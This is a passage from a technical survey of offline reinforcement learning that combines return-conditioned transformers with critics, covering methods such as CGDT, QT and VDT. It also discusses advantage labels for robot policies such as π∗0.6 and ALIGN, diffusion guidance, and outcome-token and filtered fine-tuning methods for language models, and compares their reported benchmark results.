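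Advantages can also be estimated from less complete records, since a value function can be trained on single transitions. DT's performance dropped severely when Gao and colleagues cut the recorded episodes into pieces of 50 or 15 steps, because the return-to-go depends on rewards that the pieces no longer contain.

### Values in the loss

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the return as the input and use the critic to check the policy's answer. Their critic predicts the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of the return that follows an action, and it learns these directly from recorded returns. The policy, CGDT, then minimises

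$$(a_t - \hat a_t)^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{R_t - \mu(\hat a_t)}{\sigma(\hat a_t)}\right)$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the predicted action and $\mathcal{L}$ is an expectile loss, which can penalise falling short of the request more than exceeding it. This pushes the policy towards actions whose average return matches the request. In the neglected-arm bandit, the good arm's average of 0.9 is much closer to a request for 1 than the bad arm's 0.1, and CGDT came close to the best possible result. It has no such signal at the start of the junction example, since both turns there led to recorded returns of 0.

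The Q-value regularised transformer (QT) of Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pushes towards the highest value instead of a requested one. Training alternates between two updates:

1. *The critic.* Take a window of about 20 recorded steps ending at step $t$. For each earlier step $m$, the target is

$$r_m + \gamma r_{m+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t-m-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^{t-m} \min\{Q'_1(s_t, \hat a_t),\; Q'_2(s_t, \hat a_t)\}$$

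The sum uses recorded rewards up to the end of the window. The last term is a bootstrapped value estimate for the action $\hat a_t$ that a slowly updated copy of the policy would take there. Using the smaller of two critics' estimates limits overestimation.

2. *The policy.* Minimise

$$L_{DT} - \frac{\eta}{\text{average } |Q|} \times \text{average } Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$$

The first term is DT's usual loss, which keeps the actions near the recorded ones. The second shifts them in the direction that the critic rates higher. This is essentially the DDPG+BC extraction that did well in Park and colleagues' tests, applied to a return-conditioned transformer. The weight $\eta$ decides how far the policy trusts the critic, and the right setting depends on the reward. On Walker's medium-replay data, QT scored:

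| Weight $\eta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | 88.0 | 89.2 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| All reward at the last step | 78.5 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 10.6 |

With delayed reward the critic is poor, and trusting it destroys the policy.

Two methods extend this loss. *Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (VDT; Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies each example's action error by an exponential of its advantage, so that the network copies good actions more closely. *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RVDT, which addresses the rarity of high returns by adding a penalty, on the best episodes only, for differing from an expert policy.

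Bai and colleagues show that, for normal distributions with a fixed spread, this penalty is equivalent to multiplying the best episodes' weight in the loss by $1 + \alpha$. As described earlier, a network can ignore the requested return with almost no increase in loss if only 1% of its data have high returns. With $\alpha = 9$, that 1% would get about 9% of the weight, and ignoring the return would increase the loss far more.

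DT scored an average of 100.6 over three locomotion datasets. Duplicating the best episodes raised this to 103.7, and adding a critic without any rebalancing raised it to between 104.1 and 105.6. The full method scored 109.1. On these data, duplicating episodes, which needs no value function, achieved most of the gain that the critic alone achieved.

### Choosing among actions at run time

A critic can also pick the action while the policy runs. QT gives the transformer several target returns, and the transformer produces one candidate action for each. QT takes the candidate with the highest Q-value, then subtracts the reward from every target. A GPU can compute the candidates in parallel, and the user doesn't have to choose a single target. Lin and colleagues' method works similarly, but its candidates are random samples from a frozen clone.

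VDT looks further ahead. For each candidate, the model predicts the next five steps and adds up the discounted Q-values along the way:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \gamma^i\, Q(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})$$

Each Q-value already includes all future reward, so this sum counts later rewards several times. It can rank the candidates but doesn't estimate their returns.

Hu and colleagues measured what each use of the critic contributes on Walker's medium-replay data, with three seeds per row:

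| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer with return input, no critic | 79.4 |
| Critic at run time only | 87.6 |
| Critic in the loss only | 97.7 |
| Critic in both | 98.5 |
| Critic in both, with one-step targets | 85.6 |
| Plain behaviour cloning with the critic in both | 82.2 |

Most of the gain comes from using the critic in the loss. Choosing actions at run time adds less than a point once the policy has moved towards high values. Including a long stretch of recorded rewards in the critic's target matters almost as much as using the critic in the loss.

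VDT gained more from the run-time choice. Adding it to the two loss terms raised the score from 40.5 to 60.3 on a medium point maze and from 131.8 to 145.6 on one of the pen datasets. The run-time choice alone scored 0 on the small AntMaze, so it can't replace training with the critic.

### Q-conditioned maximisation for reaching goals

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, try to get stitching without bootstrapping. Their method, GCReinSL, is for goal-reaching tasks, where the reward can be defined so that a Q-value is the discounted probability of reaching the goal:

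1. Train a generative network on the recorded episodes to estimate $Q^\beta(s,a,g)$, the probability that the behaviour policy reaches goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
2. Train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g, Q)$ with this value as an extra input. The same model learns to predict the highest such value for each state and goal, by expectile regression.
3. At run time, predict the highest value for the current state and goal, and then ask for the action that goes with it.

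Their illustration has two recorded routes, $s_0 \to s_2 \to s_3$ and $s_1 \to s_2 \to g$. They give the move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ a probability of one half of reaching $g$, since one of the two visits to $s_2$ went on to $g$. But the generative network learns only from states that occur later in the same episode, and no episode contains both $s_0$ and $g$. A network that fitted those examples perfectly would give a probability of 0. The method can therefore stitch the two routes together only if the network generalises from one episode to the other.

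GCReinSL improved both DT and the two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues on the maze datasets that Ghugare and colleagues built to require stitching, and it beat training on swapped goals. Lei and colleagues also adapted it to returns. Its success rates on six AntMaze datasets then added up to 316, compared with 126 for DT, 175 for Reinformer, 371 for CQL and 432 for IQL. These are the best scores during training, not the final ones. IQL was still far ahead of this version on all four medium and large mazes, while CQL was clearly ahead only on the two medium ones.

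### How large the gains are

These are the averages over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with the comparison scores that each paper lists:

| | Hybrid | DT | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 79.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| CGDT | 82.4 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| VDT | 84.1 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| QT | 89.8 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 77.0 |
| RVDT | 91.2 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 77.0 |

Every hybrid beats every baseline in its own paper. But the scores listed for DT and CQL differ by 5 to 7 points between papers, about as much as ACT and CGDT gain over them. About 70% of CGDT's lead over DT comes from a single dataset, Hopper medium. QT and RVDT lead by more than these discrepancies can explain.

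Tuning accounts for some of that lead. Hu and colleagues set $\eta$ separately for each dataset, from 0.001 to 5, and also chose among four settings for limiting update size. Many of the baseline scores come from the original papers, where each team tuned its method under its own rules. Yamagata and colleagues had already warned that papers mix scores from different versions of D4RL and often use only three seeds.

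The AntMaze results are much less consistent. Hu and colleagues report that QT succeeded in 59.3% of attempts on a medium maze and 53.3% on a large one. Bai and colleagues report 24.0% and 10.0% for QT on the same datasets, and 30.0% and 10.0% for their own RVDT. Both teams report 70.0% and 47.5% for IQL. Hu and colleagues ran 30 test episodes per task, which gives a standard error of about 9 points for success rates near 50%, so chance can't explain the 43-point gap between the two QT results on the large maze. If the lower figures are right, IQL remains far ahead of these hybrids on the harder mazes.

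Zheng and colleagues list VDT's medium-maze score as 30.0 in their offline comparison but 20.0 as the starting point for online training. They also report 110 on the small maze after online training, although 100 means that every attempt succeeded. On locomotion, online training raised VDT's average from 84.1 to 94.2, ahead of Online Decision Transformer's 77.9. That comparison lists IQL at 44.3 on Hopper medium after online training, whereas the Online Decision Transformer paper reported 66.8.

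With delayed reward, the size of QT's lead depends on the baseline. Over the six medium and medium-replay datasets, QT averaged 68.6 and DT 50.8, using DT scores from Yamagata and colleagues. Omori and colleagues later ran tests on the same six datasets and got 61.0 for DT and 65.1 for filtered behaviour cloning, which copies the best tenth of the episodes. QT's lead over filtered behaviour cloning is then only about 3.5 points, and QT needs two critics and careful tuning.

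### What remains of the original bargain

The hybrids differ in how much they keep of return conditioning's fixed labels and freedom from bootstrapping:

| | Where the value enters | Bootstraps? | Whose values the critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGDT | loss | no | the behaviour policy's |
| GCReinSL | input | no | the behaviour policy's |
| QDT | label | yes, before the policy trains | those of CQL's own policy |
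| ACT | label | yes, before the policy trains | the behaviour policy's, or those of better recorded actions |
| VDT | loss and run time | yes | those of better recorded actions |
| QT | loss and run time | yes, while the policy trains | the transformer's own |
| RVDT | loss | yes, while the policy trains | the transformer's own |

QT brings back all three parts of the deadly triad, since a neural network learns about a policy that didn't collect the data, using its own estimates for later steps in its targets. The 20-step window reduces the risk of instability because most of each target is recorded reward, but it also ties the values more closely to what the recorded agent did. QDT and ACT confine the instability to an earlier stage and then train the transformer on fixed labels, but any errors in the values stay in the labels.

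CGDT does not bootstrap, but it can still overestimate values because its loss evaluates the critic at the action the policy predicts, which may not appear in the data. Wang, Yang and colleagues therefore stop training the critic when its error on held-out data rises, and rely on DT's loss to keep the policy near recorded actions. ACT removes this problem by evaluating its critic only at recorded actions. CGDT's critic also estimates values only for the behaviour policy, so it offers one step of policy improvement.

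The hybrids also need more training time and memory than a value-based method alone. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, VDT took about 5 hours of offline training and 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1 hour and 1 gigabyte for IQL. Online Decision Transformer took 9 hours, so most of the computation comes from the transformer and not the critic.

### Whether the return input still matters

The requested return can still have a strong effect on a policy trained with a critic, even though it might seem redundant if the critic already identifies the best action. Hu and colleagues tested QT on Walker's medium-replay data, using the critic only in training. The policy scored 51.0 when they requested a return of 1,000 and 96.3 when they requested 4,000. When the critic also chose among several requests at run time, the score was 98.5, which suggests that the requests mainly need to include one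 that is high enough.

The input had become a less accurate control, though. A return of 1,000 on Walker is about 22 on the normalised scale, so QT overshot the request by nearly 30 points. DT, given the same request, scored 32.4. This agrees with Yang and Zhang's finding that QT follows requests less closely than DT does, a problem their Q-Align DT addresses. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that CGDT, by contrast, stayed closer to the requested return than DT did. QT and CGDT differ because of their losses, since CGDT's critic compares the action's value with the request while QT's always pushes that value higher.

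None of these ablations removes the return input alone. In Hu and colleagues' table, the plain cloning policy with a critic scored 82.2, against 98.5 for the full method, but that policy also lacks the transformer and the history. Gao and colleagues came closest with ACT, replacing the predicted advantage with the same positive number in every state. This still improved the policy on HalfCheetah's medium data, but on Hopper's it did substantially worse than the predicted advantage. Where a constant is enough, the input does little more than separate better actions from worse ones, and weighted cloning can do that without the input.

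Keeping such an input is easier to justify when a task has more than one acceptable outcome. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conditions a policy on both a target return and a cost limit, so one model can serve different cost limits without retraining. A critic that ranks actions by one fixed value can't do this, because the best action changes with the limit. The bound on the gap between the requested and actual outcomes has the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' Theorem 1, but replaces return coverage with a measure of how well the data cover the requested return and cost together. A given combination of return and cost is rarer in a dataset than either number alone, so coverage gets worse as the operator specifies more quantities.

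## Uses in robots and language models

Developers already train large models by supervised prediction on enormous datasets of uneven quality. They can add the outcome as another input without changing the loss or most of the training code, and a poor record, labelled as such, is still a correct example of poor behaviour. The model can then act at different levels of quality, depending on the label it receives. These labels are usually much coarser than Decision Transformer's returns-to-go, and are often just "good" or "bad".

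### Advantage labels for robots

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) reads camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers train VLAs mostly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The robotics company Physical Intelligence explains in its announcement *π∗0.6* (2025) that a robot trained this way easily learns to succeed half the time but rarely becomes reliable, because its small mistakes compound. The robot's own attempts show the situations that follow a mistake, but a model that simply copied those attempts would repeat the mistakes.

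The company's method, Recap, labels each recorded action as good or bad (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). A person first marks each episode as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 at every step except the last, where it is 0 for a success and a large penalty for a failure. In a successful episode, the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining, so a higher return means finishing sooner.

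A separate network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction. It fits the recorded returns directly, without bootstrapping, and gives a probability for each of 201 levels of return. The average of these levels is the value $V$. The advantage of the action at step $t$ compares the prediction then with the prediction 50 steps later:

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

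Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes. Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, and the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 3,020, the advantage is −70. (The real system rescales values to lie between −1 and 0.)

An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues set separately for each task. The policy receives the result as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the point where it predicts the actions. Training omits the text 30% of the time, so the same network also learns to act without a label. The whole procedure is:

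1. Pretrain the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, labelling all of them positive.
3. Let the robot attempt the task. In some attempts, a person takes over when something goes wrong, and these corrections always get the positive label.
4. Retrain the value function on all the data for the task, recompute the labels and retrain the policy. Both start again from their pretrained versions, which avoids drift over several rounds.
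5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 if necessary.

At run time, the program always supplies the positive label and doesn't need the value function, so the robot reacts as fast as before. According to the later conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), a training round takes an average of about 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

The threshold solves the problem, described earlier, of an operator requesting a return the data don't contain. In pretraining, about 30% of the demonstration data count as positive, and in later rounds usually about 40% of the robot's attempts do, so positive examples are always common in the data as a whole, though perhaps not in every state. The threshold also limits how far conditioning can move the policy. If 40% of the actions in some state are positive, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. For folding T-shirts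 and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only 10% of the data were positive, which allows a factor of 10.

An action can still get a good label through luck. The 50-step window limits this to luck within about a second of movement, if the value function is accurate. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues instead use the rewards for the entire episode, which takes less computation but credits an action for everything that happened afterwards.

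### Measured gains

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared the final policy with the same model after step 2, when its only training on the task had come from demonstrations. Successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and varied laundry, and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry.

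These gains come from both the labels and a lot of new data. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled in the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text says the robot learned this without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the data collected for the experiment.

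The closest thing to a test of the label itself is a comparison, on T-shirts and shorts, of Recap, weighted cloning and a version of PPO, the policy gradient method, all trained on the same robot data. Recap had by far the highest throughput, and the other two struggled to improve on the policy from step 2. Weighted cloning succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly. Amin and colleagues describe the gaps in words and a chart, without exact figures.

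PPO was at a disadvantage here. It needs the probability of each action, which this kind of model doesn't readily provide, so Amin and colleagues used an approximation. It also relies on fresh data, so they had to restrict it to very small policy changes to keep training on old data stable. The experiment therefore shows that PPO is a poor way to reuse a fixed set of robot recordings, but it doesn't show how PPO would do with unlimited attempts. New attempts are expensive on real hardware. *WCM* (2026), a paper on value models for robots, uses Recap and weighted cloning instead of training on fresh data alone, because each attempt risks damaging the arm.

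### Tests by other groups

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, tested labels of this kind on two real robots. For each task they recorded 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that deliberately included mistakes and retries. Success rates over 30 attempts were:

| Training data | Label | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | none | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Both kinds | none | 50.0% | 3.3% |
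| Both kinds | in the style of π∗0.6, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Both kinds | ALIGN's, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Both kinds | ALIGN's, in every layer of the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The π∗0.6-style label made no difference to bowl stacking but raised key hanging from one success to eight. This tested only the labelling recipe, not the full system, which had far more data and was pretrained with labels.

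ALIGN changes both how the labels are made and how the model receives them. Its labels come from a network that compares two images and predicts "good" or "bad" directly, whereas Recap predicts a value for each image, subtracts one from the other and applies a threshold. In held-out bowl-stacking recordings, ALIGN's labels missed 21% of the good moments, compared with 29% for π∗0.6-style labels. ALIGN also feeds the label into every layer of the part of the network that generates movements, using adaptive normalisation, much as Decoupled DT does with the return. A label given as text must first pass through the language part of the model, and the predicted movement may hardly depend on it.

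The second change raised bowl stacking from 21 successes to 27 and key hanging from 12 to 17, though chance could explain part of these gains. Another experiment supports the idea. A policy that received the task's name only as text never unscrewed a bottle cap, but it succeeded 73.3% of the time when the name also went into every layer.

ALIGN's success rate on key hanging fell to 33.3% when its labels had three levels instead of two. Wang, Qiu and colleagues point out that the "good" and "bad" labels measure progress through the task, not a calibrated advantage.

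They did not include a policy gradient method, and neither did the comparison in *RePO-VLA* (2026), which tested the labelling part of Recap against a method that deliberately collects recoveries from failure. The team used an open reimplementation of Recap because the official code was unavailable, and concluded that neither method was consistently better.

Other robot systems follow the critic's gradient instead. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises π∗0.6 because its rounds of collection and retraining are slow and because a label doesn't show the policy which way to change an action. The paper's method learns Q-values by bootstrapping and updates one policy while 16 two-armed robots work. It reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including making tea and cocktails. The tasks differ from those of Amin and colleagues, so the success rates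 aren't comparable. For delicate movements, Physical Intelligence itself trains a small separate policy on top of the VLA from minutes or hours of practice. Its post on RL tokens describes this approach and presents Recap as the method for broad improvement with large amounts of data.

### Strengthening the label with guidance

As described earlier, an operator can strengthen the effect of conditioning at run time by raising the reweighting factor to a power $w$:

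$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\beta(a \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

With $w = 0$ this is the behaviour policy, and with $w = 1$ it is ordinary conditioning. Computing it directly would be hard when an action is a long list of joint angles, but *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, makes it easy for models that build an action gradually out of random noise.

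π∗0.6 is such a model. It uses *flow matching*, in which the network learns a velocity that carries a random starting point towards a realistic action over several small steps. Taking the logarithm of the formula above turns the ratio into a difference and the power into a multiplier. Because the velocity is linearly related to the gradient of the log-probability, the program only has to run the network twice at each step, with and without the label, and combine the results:

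$$v = v_{\text{no label}} + w\,\big(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{no label}}\big)$$

Guidance exaggerates the difference between good actions and average ones. If at some step the network would move the gripper 2 cm to the left without a label and 3 cm with the label "good", guidance moves it 4 cm with $w = 2$ and 5 cm with $w = 3$.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, by Frans, Park and colleagues, tested this in simulation. They trained a value function by implicit Q-learning and marked an action as good if its advantage was zero or more. All the methods used the same value function, and the researchers picked the best setting of each one's main parameter. The averages, as success rates over four seeds, come to:

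| | Weighted cloning, diffusion policy | Flow Q-learning | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine OGBench tasks | 27.8 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Eight Robomimic tasks | 45.6 | 38.0 | 56.3 |

Flow Q-learning trains the policy along the critic's gradient. DDPG, an older method of the same type, averaged only 2.4 on the OGBench tasks. This is surprising because a similar method did best in Park and colleagues' earlier study. However, the researchers tried only three settings for DDPG here, and results varied between seeds by up to 43 points on one maze. The advantage of guidance that depends least on these comparisons is that $w$ can change after training, while the other methods need a new training run for every setting.

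In theory, $w$ shouldn't matter with these labels. An action's advantage is either above zero or not, so the ideal factor is the same for all good actions and zero for the rest. Raising it to a power changes nothing. The paper acknowledges this but reports that larger values of $w$ help. The gain must therefore come from the network's imperfect fit, which leaves some probability on bad actions for guidance to remove.

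Guidance also works without a value function when the condition is a goal. On 24 OGBench tasks, raising $w$ from 1 to 3 increased the average success rate of a goal-conditioned clone from 16.6% to 22.2%. In a two-level version, where one policy proposes intermediate places and another moves towards them, the average success rate over 17 tasks rose from 27.9% to 40.6%.

On real robots, Amin and colleagues found that high values of $w$ push actions to the edge of what the network has learned and make movements too aggressive. They rely mainly on the threshold and add moderate guidance, with $w$ between 1.5 and 2.5, where it is useful. Two later robot papers, *DistAL* (2026) and *Value as Memory* (2026), also train on a yes-or-no advantage label and apply guidance at run time. Guidance can also be combined with policy gradients. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) adds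 an unlabelled branch to a PPO policy and mixes the two outputs in the same way.

### Reward tokens in language models

Outcome labels were used at large scale in language models before they were in robots. Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues published in 2022, samples text from a model and scores it, for instance for toxicity. It sorts the samples into bands by score and puts a special token for the band before each one. The model then trains on all the samples with the usual next-word loss, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Prompted with the token for the best band, it generates new samples, and the cycle repeats. This is the online loop of the 2019 methods with text in place of episodes. In the researchers' tests, Quark reduced toxicity slightly more than PPO did.

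Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining in 2023. They scored passages of the training text and marked each with a token meaning "acceptable" or "unacceptable". To generate text, they gave the model the "acceptable" token. This cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, and preserved the model's abilities better than removing the bad passages did. A model can still learn grammar and facts from a toxic web page, just as a robot can still learn how to grasp from a failed attempt.

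SteerLM, which Nvidia researchers published the same year, replaces the single score with several, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. One model learns from human ratings to predict these scores, then labels a larger set of responses with them. A second model learns to write a response given the question and the scores. After training, the user can set the scores. The researchers presented SteerLM as an alternative to using policy gradients to train on human feedback.

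### Fine-tuning on successful samples

A simpler method has become more common than reward tokens. The developer samples many answers, keeps those that a grader accepts and fine-tunes the model on them. This is filtered behaviour cloning applied to the model's own output. Russo describes it as a core component of current *post-training*, the stage after a model learns to predict general text. His examples include STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer, and work that trains models on the tool calls that proved useful.

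Text suits this method because generating it is deterministic, so no outside luck separates the successes from the failures. If a model answers a mathematics question correctly in 5 of 100 samples, a model fitted perfectly to the distribution of correct answers would answer correctly every time. In practice, the network fits thousands of questions at once and generalises imperfectly, so one round of training doesn't achieve this. Questions that the model never answers correctly contribute nothing.

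Developers lose little by discarding failures when they can easily generate another hundred samples from a language model. Robot attempts are slow and risk damage, which is probably why labelling methods that let developers keep every attempt are more popular in robotics.

Current post-training adds policy gradients to fine-tuning on successes. GRPO, for example, samples several answers to a question, makes the above-average ones more probable and the others less so, and then samples again. As shown earlier, fine-tuning on a pool of successes starts in the same direction as the basic policy gradient and differs only in reusing the same samples for many updates. Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, leaves the expected direction unchanged and reduces noise. Russo cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, as using fine-tuning on successes to stabilise its reinforcement learning.

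There is still little evidence on whether outcome labels work better than policy gradient methods. The method of de Vries and colleagues, described earlier, matched standard policy gradient methods on two tasks, but it keeps collecting new episodes and uses no labels. Quark's comparison with PPO used small models by today's standards. None of this work compares outcome labels with GRPO on the same large language model with the same samples and computation.
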